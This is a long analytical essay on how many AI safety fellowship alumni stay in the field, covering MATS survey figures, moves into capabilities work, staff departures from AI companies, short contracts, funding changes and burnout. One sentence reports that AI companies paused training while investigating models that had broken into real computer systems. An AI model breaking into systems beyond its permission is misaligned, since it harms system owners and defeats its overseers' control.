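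|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 2 years | 10 | 90% |
| Winter 2023–24 | About 18 months | 10 | 90% |
| Summer 2024 | About 1 year | 23 | 100% |
| Winter 2024–25 | About 6 months | 30 | 93% |
| Summer 2025 | None, or a few weeks | 33 | 97% |

The share is lowest in the two oldest groups, as one would expect if a few people leave each year, though it doesn't fall steadily with time. But only one respondent in each of those two groups was outside an AI safety organization, and MATS's own summary of the survey gives lower figures than its table. Even if the sample were random, finding nine out of ten people in the field would be compatible with a true share as low as 56%. This sample wasn't random, because people chose whether to reply, and the ten from winter 2023–24 are only about a sixth of that program's scholars. The last row is practically useless as a measure of retention, since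 those respondents were still in the program or had just finished it.

The table also lists repeat participants under their latest cohort. According to a comment on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done the program before. Someone who first took part in 2023 and returned in 2025 has shown at least some persistence, but the table lists them as a newcomer. Grouping people by the date of their first program would correct this.

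A more useful table would have separate columns for the number of alumni in each cohort, the number the program traced, the number who had ever entered the field, and the number still in it. With cohorts of 60 to 120 people, the yearly percentages would vary a lot by chance, so MATS might combine its cohorts by calendar year. Its first alumni finished the program almost five years ago, which is long enough to fill in four rows.

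## Moves into capabilities work and departures from AI companies

A departure from AI safety matters more if the person goes on to train more powerful models. Estimates of the share of alumni who work on capabilities range from about 1% to about 10%, partly because people disagree about which jobs count. Reporters have covered many departures of safety staff from AI companies, but this coverage can exaggerate the field's losses because some of those people went on to do safety work for another employer.

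### Routes into capabilities work

The most direct route into capabilities work is a job on a model-training team straight after a fellowship. Fellowships teach skills that these teams also want, and staff at frontier AI companies supervise many MATS fellows. In a 2023 reply to critics of fast-growing programs, MATS said it advertised mostly within the AI safety and effective altruism communities, expected applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk, and paid much less than its median participant could earn in an industry internship. These precautions discourage people who only want a way into the AI industry, but they don't stop participants from changing their minds later.

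Transfers within a company are harder to see from outside. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to join a safety team at Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that doesn't identify the team. Reorganizations make it even harder to tell safety work from capabilities work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI's safety teams now answer to a vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research lead. Someone there might gradually shift from testing models to improving them without ever making a move that an evaluator could date.

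A third route is to found a company whose product gradually shifts towards capabilities. MATS counts 10% of its older alumni as co-founders of AI safety startups that are still active, and customers may care more about a tool's usefulness than its effect on AI risk. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd described how a safety technique can end up advancing capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to steer models safely, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the sales created demand for more powerful models. A startup that makes AI agents more reliable could have the same effect, even if its founders never decide to leave AI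 safety.

### Pay, computing power and trust in the employer

In the same interview, Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer at a frontier AI company earns around $350,000 a year. Kidd would also bet that mid-level and senior staff make over $1 million, even on safety teams, but had no private data. Kidd believed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, offers more than $300,000 for most roles. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, paid its research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though it might have raised that since. A researcher who stays at a nonprofit for $170,000 a year instead of earning $350,000 at a company gives up $900,000 over five years, not counting any shares.

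According to Kidd, frontier AI companies pay safety researchers at the same rates as other staff, so the pay gap is between nonprofits and companies, not between safety and capabilities work. Pay can help explain why alumni leave nonprofits for companies, but not why someone already on a company's safety team would transfer to model training. It may still matter indirectly, since anyone who joins a company's safety team for the salary could later transfer to capabilities work there.

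Owning shares could encourage employees to stay at AI companies or make it easier for them to leave. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who are waiting to sell have a strong reason to stay. Once they have sold, some could afford to work for a nonprofit or pay other people to do so. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects donors from Anthropic to provide much more money for AI safety soon.

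Most people don't seem to join fellowships for the money. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, which had been $4,800 a month in summer 2023. But giving up that amount for a few months is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up $180,000 a year for the rest of a career.

Computing power attracts some researchers more than others. MATS budgets $12,000 of computing power for each fellow, but most spend far less. Kidd thinks people studying how models work internally can do excellent research on freely available models, which now match the best models of the previous generation. Research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one benefits more from access to the newest models.

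The respondent who was about to join Anthropic mentioned several attractions: useful alignment research, experience with frontier models and the engineering behind them, a stronger résumé, and savings. The job was on a safety team, so these didn't conflict, but a model-training team at the same company could have offered all of them except the alignment research.

People can also come to see capabilities work as a form of safety work if they trust their employer more than its rivals. Staff at several companies can reason this way at once, though they cannot all be working for the most responsible one. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the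 dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". By his account, they reasoned that no rival would act as responsibly, so the world would be safer if Anthropic won. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, broadly agreed, and said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

### Three jobs in the MATS survey

MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents to its 2024 survey worked on capabilities. It calculated this by dividing five people by 72 respondents, but two of the five had not completed the program early enough for the survey to cover them, and two others had replied too late to be included in the statistics. That left one person, or 1.4%. The 4.1% mentioned earlier includes the two late replies.

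Three people remained on the list after the correction. One told MATS they were on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another said they did both alignment and pretraining there. The third worked on startups meant to make AI safer, at Entrepreneur First's def/acc incubator.

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, when the model learns from enormous amounts of text and gains much of its general ability. The first job is therefore capabilities work by almost any definition, although someone who believes Anthropic's success makes the world safer might defend it on safety grounds. The second job combines safety and capabilities work, and its main aim depends on how the person divides their time. The third looks more like safety work. The incubator's name is short for "defensive acceleration", the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people, but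 the respondent chose the capabilities category.

Respondents could choose more than one category, and MATS says that some members of company safety teams chose both alignment and capabilities. That was reasonable, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Kidd goes further and says that "all safety work is capabilities work". If any contribution to stronger models counted as capabilities work, much of the work done by the 78% that MATS reports as working on alignment might count too. If only the main aim counts, one of the three jobs is clearly capabilities work, another might be, and the third probably isn't.

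The survey would be weak evidence even if everyone agreed on which jobs count as capabilities work. It had 72 respondents out of roughly 157 alumni. With a random sample of that size, finding one person in capabilities work would be compatible with as many as eight in the whole group, or 5%. The respondents weren't a random sample, and alumni who had joined a model-training team may have been reluctant to tell a safety program.

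More recent data from MATS suggest that a higher share of alumni work on capabilities. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay, who calls MATS fellows "our alumni", writes that eight work in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni are in safety, then about 10% work on capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey. Clay's estimate that 4.5% of fellowship alumni worked at frontier AI companies outside safety teams is between those two figures.

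The difference between 1.4% and 10% doesn't show that alumni have been leaving safety work for capabilities work. The newer figure covers more cohorts and comes from different records, and some of the people it counts may have gone directly from the fellowship to a capabilities job. MATS could clarify this by reporting how many of the people counted had held a safety job first.

### The ratio argument

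Another commenter in that discussion argues that MATS does some good even if many alumni go into capabilities, because safety is by far the smaller field. In the commenter's invented example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS sends 500 people into each field, the ratio falls to 7:1. The commenter considers an even split very pessimistic, and so expects the real effect to be better.

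The arithmetic is right, but the test is extremely lenient. If the fields start with C capabilities researchers and S safety researchers, and a program adds c and s, then

(C + c) ÷ (S + s) < C ÷ S whenever c ÷ s < C ÷ S

If 10 people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, a program could send 900 alumni into capabilities and only 100 into safety and still improve the ratio to 9.9:1, though few funders would want to pay for such a program.

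Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on what would make AI safer. Suppose that dangerous AI will arrive once capabilities researchers have done 100,000 researcher-years of work. Without the program, 10,000 capabilities researchers take 10 years to do this, and 1,000 safety researchers complete 10,000 researcher-years in that time. With the program's extra 500 researchers on each side, dangerous AI arrives after about 9.5 years, but safety researchers complete about 14,300 researcher-years first. If safety depends mainly on the amount of research done in time, the program helps. If it depends on laws, treaties and public debate, which may need time more than researchers, the program leaves nearly six months less for them.

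The ratio also gives every researcher equal weight. In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS estimated that adding one typical fellow to safety offset adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation and safety had more easy discoveries left. But someone on a frontier AI company's pretraining team is not a typical capabilities researcher. With eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, MATS's estimate implies that the eight offset 40 to 80 typical capabilities researchers. The program would then do net harm only if the one in capabilities sped up progress more than those 40 to 80 would.

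The commenter who gave the 8:1 figure now thinks one typical safety researcher offsets about 100 capabilities researchers, though they don't consider 10 crazy. At 100, the eight safety researchers in that ratio would offset 800 capabilities researchers. These estimates are all personal judgments, and a critic who thought most alignment research useless would put them near zero.

The original example also leaves out what the alumni would have done otherwise. It assumes that all 1,000 would have worked outside both fields, which is only one of many possibilities. In each row of this table, the program produces the same 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers:

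| What the 1,000 alumni would have done without the program | Ratio without it | Ratio with it |
|---|---|---|
| All work outside both fields | 10:1 | 7:1 |
| 800 work in capabilities, 200 outside both fields | 10.8:1 | 7:1 |
| 500 work in safety, 500 outside both fields | 6.7:1 | 7:1 |

In the second row, the program reduces the number of capabilities researchers by 300, although 500 of its alumni become capabilities researchers. In the third, it adds 500 capabilities researchers and no safety researchers. MATS believed in 2023 that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway, because the median participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics and only 10% were undergraduates. That would put MATS closer to the second row. However, people motivated enough to get through a selective safety program may have been unusually likely to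 find safety work without it, as in the third row.

Refusing to train people would probably not have slowed the companies much. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay that criticizes funders for holding back new organizations, describes an influential 2022 memo against building a mass movement around AI safety. Frontier AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year. If the 10,000 capabilities researchers in the example doubled within a year, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would be 20:1 without the program and 13.7:1 with it. The 500 capabilities researchers from the program would make up less than 5% of that year's increase.

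### Safety-minded people on capabilities teams

Some people argue that capabilities teams are better with safety-minded members than without them. The commenter who proposed the ratio argument suggests that researchers who know about AI risk are a little more likely to move into safety in response to new evidence. These researchers might also use what they learned from safety research to build stronger models, but the commenter expects the overall effect to be positive. Kidd similarly argues that if a company sold models that were safer and nearly as good as the best, its rivals could no longer use the excuse that safety is impractical, and governments would have a standard to enforce. Kidd added that this didn't justify the current race, which "seems very reckless".

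The main worry is that an AI company changes its employees more than they change it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told a reporter in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the majority's views and the staff's own incentives shape what people at a company consider reasonable. He therefore found it unsurprising that companies conclude it would be good for humanity if they won. Another commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay judges programs partly by where their alumni go, and distrusts those that mostly send people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI.

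Employees of AI companies have had some influence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated models that had broken into real computer systems. Nolan describes the pauses as partly a response to the letter. But OpenAI also said that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

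Coxon's experience suggests that insiders can also have influence by leaving. Huamani (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention in the following days, partly sustained by AI companies' own chief executives calling for a slowdown. Coxon's three years of training models probably made the warning more credible. But very few resignations attract this much attention, so the chance of resigning to similar effect is a poor reason to take a capabilities job.

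Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Marks also endorsed parts of the warning without resigning. People with similar views of the risk can therefore make opposite decisions about where to work, so whether someone resigns or stays is not a reliable sign of how concerned they are.

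### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

The best-known figure on departures of safety staff is Kokotajlo's estimate, which Goldman reported in Fortune in August 2024, that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left within several months. About 30 people had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and about 16 remained. The estimate comes from one person who had already left the company, and it depends on whom he counted as AGI safety staff, since OpenAI employed other people to work on the safety of its existing products.

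Kokotajlo described the exits as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated more on products. He also believed the company had become more reluctant to let staff publish research on AGI risks, and that its communications and lobbying staff had more say over what could be published. But he could not speak for everyone who left, and people may resign for reasons they don't make public, such as burnout.

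A loss of 14 people out of 30 is 47%, but this is turnover at one employer. The field's own loss from those departures could be anywhere between none of the 14 and all of them, depending on where they went. The later careers of four prominent leavers show how much the answer varies:

- Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic. Leike changed employer without leaving the field.
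- Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company that aims to build superintelligence safely. Whether Sutskever is still in the field depends on whether building such a system can count as safety work.
- John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, announced a move to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment. Schulman left about six months later and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a company that develops AI models and tools for training them.
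- Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI. This counts as staying if the definition of AI safety includes forecasting and public warnings.

A survey in late 2024 would have counted Schulman as still in the field, but one a year later would probably have counted him as having left for capabilities work. Famous researchers can also found companies or choose among employers more easily than most, so these four may be weak evidence about the rest of the 14.

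OpenAI dissolved its superintelligence team after Leike left, but according to Kokotajlo, some of the team's members moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could work on similar projects. A count based on team names would have wrongly classified them as leaving AI safety.

### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter about wanting to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry. This is the clearest public example of a safety researcher planning to leave the field, though Sharma may not have followed through. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in a New York Times essay. Hitzig had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models as well as on early safety policies, so it is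 debatable whether this was a departure from AI safety.

Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI became public in July. According to Stan, Heidecke had joined as an AI safety analyst in 2021 and had been head of safety systems since 2024. News coverage treated the departure as another loss for safety at OpenAI. In a study of retention, it also counts as about five years in the field, or longer if Heidecke takes another safety job. That week, Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic.

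Coxon's resignation in September was different, because Coxon had researched how to train models. By that description, Coxon left capabilities work, though headlines about a researcher quitting over AI risk make it easy to count Coxon among the safety staff who left. If Coxon's next job is in AI safety, Coxon will be entering the field. A program that counts alumni who move from safety to capabilities should also count those who move the other way, and neither the 1.4% nor the 8:1 figure measures how many do.

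In October, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after leading the safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies are not careful enough and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson objected to the company's culture, not to the work, so it is plausible that he will move elsewhere in the field.

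After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson reported being among its longest-serving employees, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This could reflect rapid growth as well as staff leaving quickly. If a company doubles in size every year and nobody ever leaves, only about 9% of its staff will have been there for at least three and a half years. If it triples every year, the share is about 2%.

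Some departures are involuntary. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Public accounts of safety researchers leaving companies are mostly about people who chose to leave and wanted to explain why. People who lose their jobs, or who transfer to a team that trains models, have much less reason to announce it.

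## Short contracts and the shortage of permanent posts

Some people leave AI safety without deciding to. A fellowship ends or a grant runs out, and they live on savings while they apply for the next post. If the applications fail, they take a job outside the field, perhaps meaning to come back. In a program's records, these exits look the same as a deliberate career change.

Fellows may have little time to look for a permanent job before their money runs out. MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month for its ten-week program in autumn 2026, or about $11,500 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. A fellow who saved the whole stipend and then spent $3,000 a month would use it up in less than four months.

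Short contracts also mean that people have to find new work more often. The table shows how many people would still be in the field just after three years if everyone had the same chance of finding new work each time a contract ended and nobody left for any other reason.

| Length of each contract | Chance of finding the next one | Still in the field after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 80% | 26% |
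| 6 months | 90% | 53% |
| 1 year | 80% | 51% |
| 1 year | 90% | 73% |

The chance of renewal varies between people, and those who win one contract are probably more likely to win the next, so more would remain than the table suggests. Still, a person on six-month contracts needs a 95% chance of renewal each time to be as likely to stay as someone in a permanent job with a 10% yearly exit rate.

Competition is hardest at the start. Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. Extensions are much easier to get. Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* (2025) reports that 70% of fellows in the latest cohort who applied for an extension received funding for up to six months. People who never get a first position don't count towards attrition, but the field loses them too. In *AI safety research landscape through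 the lens of fellowships*, Garg says he spent several months applying for short-term AI safety posts in 2026, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far".

### Five months after a MATS extension

The most detailed record of what happens when program funding stops is the follow-up of MATS's spring 2024 extension, which reached 18 of the 36 participants:

| Situation in December 2024 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
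| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| Studying for a PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Working at an established organization | 3 | About 17% |
| Unemployed | 3 | 17% |
| Co-founder of a new safety organization | 1 | 6% |

These categories leave one person out. MATS's summary also gives a lower employment figure, with only 6%, or one person, working at a technical safety organization. The two figures may be compatible. One respondent was learning skills in industry outside AI safety, and another had a non-safety technical job at a frontier AI company. If MATS counted both among the three people at established organizations, only the third was at a safety organization.

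Even if all three people at established organizations were among the 11 who worked full-time on AI safety, at least six of the 11 must have been independent researchers or doctoral students. Their work may have been as useful as a salaried researcher's, but the independent researchers would soon need another grant, and the students would need jobs when they graduated.

Three unemployed people are too few to give a reliable rate. Depending on what the other 18 participants were doing, unemployment in the whole group could have been between 8% and 58%. The result is also two years old, and fellows on the longer extensions that MATS now funds have more time to look for work.

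Sixteen participants had described their plans near the end of the extension, and almost all wanted to join an existing organization. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and succeeded, and at least one person with this plan was unemployed. Two people who had planned to do a PhD were doing one. At least 60% worried about their technical readiness, for example because leading companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas, and a similar share mentioned unstable funding. A few wondered whether their best realistic option was to do MATS again.

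MATS attributes the unemployment partly to the gap between the number of safety jobs and the number of people who want them. It also mentions weak backup plans, uneven technical skills and the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and it thinks it partly failed to prepare these alumni for life after the program. Career coaching can help with some of these problems, but if the number of jobs is fixed, it mainly changes which applicants get them.

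### Why employers turn junior researchers away

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them in technical AI safety. They described many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so an organization may have money for more staff but be unable to take them on. Employers therefore hold out for people who can choose their own research problems and contribute with little guidance.

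Employers in this position need to avoid bad hires, and they trust a colleague who has worked with a candidate more than interviews, credentials or publications. Fellowships help by giving candidates a mentor who can vouch for them. But some interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A capable fellow can therefore finish a program without the evidence employers want, and with no obvious way to get it except another temporary post.

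Supervision was one of several obstacles. Some larger organizations had room for more people but couldn't get approval for the posts. Frontier AI companies mostly had their existing engineers, who knew the company's systems, build safety methods into their products. In governance, where Teichman did fewer interviews, employers wanted people with direct experience of government.

Teichman presents these findings as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't count how many interviewees held each view. Job advertisements are consistent with these findings. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. About 32 had explicitly senior titles, and only about four were open to people early in their careers. Internships and fellowships counted as early-career roles, so some of those four may have been temporary.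 But about half the roles fell into neither group, and a strong former fellow might have had a chance at some of them. The count also misses any jobs that organizations offer directly to their own fellows.

Claims of a talent shortage are compatible with this, because employers lack particular kinds of people. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), an essay announcing a new training program by the organizations Kairos and Constellation, reports that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. It says that vacancies for program managers, chiefs of staff and similar posts often attract hundreds of applications but no more than five qualified candidates. The essay is based on its writers' own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior people, and its writers were promoting a program for such generalists. But Teichman agrees with them that junior researchers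 are not the main shortage.

An alum who can't get a research job could therefore stay in AI safety by moving into management or operations, though the essay suggests that research fellows rarely do this. Its answer to the shortage is a residency that also lasts three months, with the hope of placing most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within a year of the residency's end.

### Fellowship places and full-time jobs

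The same essay projects that about 20 research fellowships will take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them in technical work. The projected intake is about twice the number of staff, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one counts a year's fellows and the other counts people in full-time jobs.

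The first number is a total of places over a year, while the second is the number of staff at one time. Many of the places are part-time, including those at SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and one person can fill two of them in a year. The staff estimate covers only organizations that its compiler could find and recognize as doing AI safety work. After a reader objected that this left out many academics and others, the compiler agreed that the field was larger. Kairos and Constellation's essay itself puts the number of researchers at a few thousand.

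It would be more useful to compare the people who look for jobs in a year with the jobs that open up:

openings per year = current staff × (growth rate + exit rate)

The growth analysis found that technical staff numbers had been rising by 21% a year. If that rate holds for the whole field and 10% of staff leave each year, a field of 1,100 people has about 340 openings a year, and a field of 3,000 has about 930. If 1,900 different people fill the fellowship places and half of them look for a full-time safety job afterwards, there are 950 candidates, which is nearly three per opening in the smaller field and about one in the larger. Experienced people from other fields will also take some of the openings, so fellows' real chances are worse than these ratios imply.

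Job advertisements were increasing before this year's expansion of fellowships. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that the organization's job board listed an average of 105 AI-related roles a month in 2024 (about 1,260 over the year), up from 63 a month in 2023. These figures don't distinguish jobs that a recent fellow could get from jobs that require ten years' experience.

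### Circulation among temporary posts

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2026 that high retention in AI safety, such as the 80% that MATS reports, may mostly reflect people moving between temporary positions. Most MATS fellows continue into an extension, few people in the 2024 follow-up had jobs at established organizations, and employers mainly want senior staff. People could therefore stay in AI safety for years without finding a stable job.

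The commenter compared this with the situation of postdoctoral researchers, who work on fixed-term contracts after a PhD while competing for few permanent academic jobs. Some AI safety fellowships pay well, so the two groups are alike more in their insecurity than in their pay. Fellows are worse off in one respect, because fellowships last months while postdoc contracts usually last years. The commenter also noted that there seems to be no census that separates permanent staff from fellows, grant holders and job seekers.

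Without a census, the argument is plausible but unproven. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, more than a third of the people counted as in the field were independent researchers, but some of them may have chosen independence over a job. Moving from one fellowship to another seems less common, since Clay found a later fellowship on only 11% of alumni profiles. That figure excludes people who moved to a grant, a doctorate or a fixed-term job, so the total share moving between temporary positions could be much higher.

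Moving from one fellowship to another is also not necessarily a failure. A reader of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* replied that some people need two fellowships to change career instead of one. Teichman's interviews support this, because employers want to observe candidates for longer and a second fellowship lets them do so. The kind of program matters too. Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, and going from part-time SPAR to full-time MATS is a natural progression. Clay also found 13 between GovAI and ERA, but both of those fellowships are full-time, so the benefit of doing the second is less obvious.

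Clay's dataset might help show whether people who take several fellowships are gaining skills or just waiting for a permanent job. An evaluator could compare the share of people who had a job lasting at least a year within twelve months of finishing a first, second or third fellowship. If the share rose with each fellowship, that would suggest that repeated fellowships make people more employable. A flat share would be harder to interpret, because the strongest candidates get jobs after their first fellowship and never appear in the later groups.

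A year of good research on a grant contributes as much to a program's impact as a year of the same research in a permanent job. But people who move between short contracts lose time to applications and gaps in employment, and the insecurity is a strain. Short contracts could also delay attrition. If people can put up with temporary work for three or four years, perhaps until they want a mortgage or children, a survey after two years will count them as still in the field a year or two before they leave.

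### Grants to individuals

Some people rely on individual grants between posts, so the closure of a single fund can affect them. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the two main funders of the 2024 MATS extension, announced in 2026 that it was shutting down. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support one person for some months.

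In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the head of the Long-Term Future Fund explained that it was closing because other grantmakers had set up large programs, its managers had other valuable work to do, and some grants, including those to individuals, were legally complicated for its parent organization. Lack of money was not the reason, and about $2.8 million of what remained was to go to existing applicants and similar projects. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, another source of grants, is also closing.

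The replacements may provide more money in total. EA Funds has started a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million, enough for only 23 grants of the old average size, but hopes to raise several times more. A separate platform, Lightcone Commons, planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Individuals can apply to both.

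Delay is the greater risk for someone between posts. EA Funds warned that its replies would be slower during the new fund's first months, and acknowledged that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. Someone with four months of savings could wait for only one or two of Lightcone Commons's quarterly rounds. No follow-up has yet shown whether the change of funds has pushed anyone out of the field.

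More money won't create permanent posts unless there are organizations to offer them. EA Funds expects a large increase in donations and considers organizations scarcer than money. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) likewise says there is more important work than organizations to do it, and offers founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding. A successful founder could create jobs for several former fellows. But a new organization also needs senior researchers to supervise them, so money alone would only partly relieve the shortage of posts.

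### AI agents and demand for junior researchers

The people Teichman interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Some teams at frontier AI companies already had AI agents writing whole software features. The agents took over much of the routine work but made experience more valuable. Senior engineers got much more out of them because they could recognize and correct badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and someone had to rewrite later.

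When interviewed, organizations still wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments within an established line of research. Most of the technical organizations expected that people who could start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. Fellows usually work on problems a mentor has chosen, so many programs may be giving them the most practice in the skills employers expect to need less.

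Anthropic's recruitment is consistent with that forecast. In November 2026 it invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for research placements of six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year (Anthropic, 2026). Applicants need no background in machine learning, and Anthropic explains that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve. Junior fellows may increasingly compete for permanent jobs with people who have led research for decades.

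None of this shows that junior hiring has fallen. There is no earlier count to compare with the 69 vacancies in June 2026, and the shortage of supervisors could explain why so few were open to beginners. A reader asked how well MATS's previous hiring report, from 2024, had held up. Teichman had not formally checked but thought its categories of researcher were still sound.

If the forecast is right, recent alumni will find it harder to stay than earlier ones did. Fellows who finished in 2022 have had four years to become the senior researchers employers want, but those who finished in 2026 may still be on a first grant when demand for junior work falls.

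## Burnout, changes in private life and moves to other causes

Some people leave AI safety jobs they could have kept. They may be exhausted, have a partner who needs to live elsewhere, or have decided that other work matters more. These exits are harder to study than the end of a contract, because a résumé shows when someone left but not why, and people often have several reasons. The evidence is mainly one small survey and a handful of forum posts, along with research on academics, who work under some of the same pressures.

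### From exhaustion to departure

Burnout is lasting strain from work. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) divides it into emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (a cold or cynical attitude to the work and the people involved) and reduced personal accomplishment (feeling ineffective). The paper combines 148 studies and four databases, covering mostly doctoral students. In the studies that measured burnout, feeling ineffective was its most severe part. AI safety researchers may be especially prone to this feeling, since they can work for years without any clear sign that they have made a catastrophe less likely.

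A researcher's path out of the field might start with working most evenings and no longer recovering between deadlines. As their work slows, they put in more hours to compensate, which makes the exhaustion worse. They then cut their hours, turn down projects and see less of their colleagues. By the time a friend offers them a job at a software company, they have already withdrawn from most of their work in the field. But people can recover at any point before that, and someone who has cut back to three days a week is still in the field.

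Withdrawal can also reinforce itself. A commenter on Savoie's 2018 post about people who drifted away from effective altruism suggested that members who do less for a while start to feel like impostors at the movement's events. They stop going, lose touch with the friends who kept them motivated, and do even less. This was a guess, but it would explain why a short period of exhaustion sometimes leads people to leave permanently.

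The Generator Residency is based at Constellation, where people from many AI safety organizations work. According to a fellow participant, one resident in the summer of 2026 arrived with good connections in AI safety and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. The resident burned out quickly, moved back toward a more conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing before the program. The fellow participant didn't think the workload alone explained this. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and people in the San Francisco Bay Area often talk about AI at lunch, at home with housemates, and at evening events.

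In a count of residents who found safety jobs, this person would probably be listed among those who never entered the field. The count would not show that they did less AI safety work after the program than before it. But the account is second-hand, and the person who gave it acknowledged that the residency and Constellation were both unusually intense.

### Greenberg's survey

The best figures on strain come from Spencer Greenberg, who founded ClearerThinking.org, a website about psychology and self-improvement. His team surveyed about 80 people who work on AI safety, other existential risks (threats that could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), animal welfare and other causes. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives the results:

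| Problem connected with the work | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six problems from the list. About half (52%) said these problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or depression. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest, stay motivated and keep work within limits.

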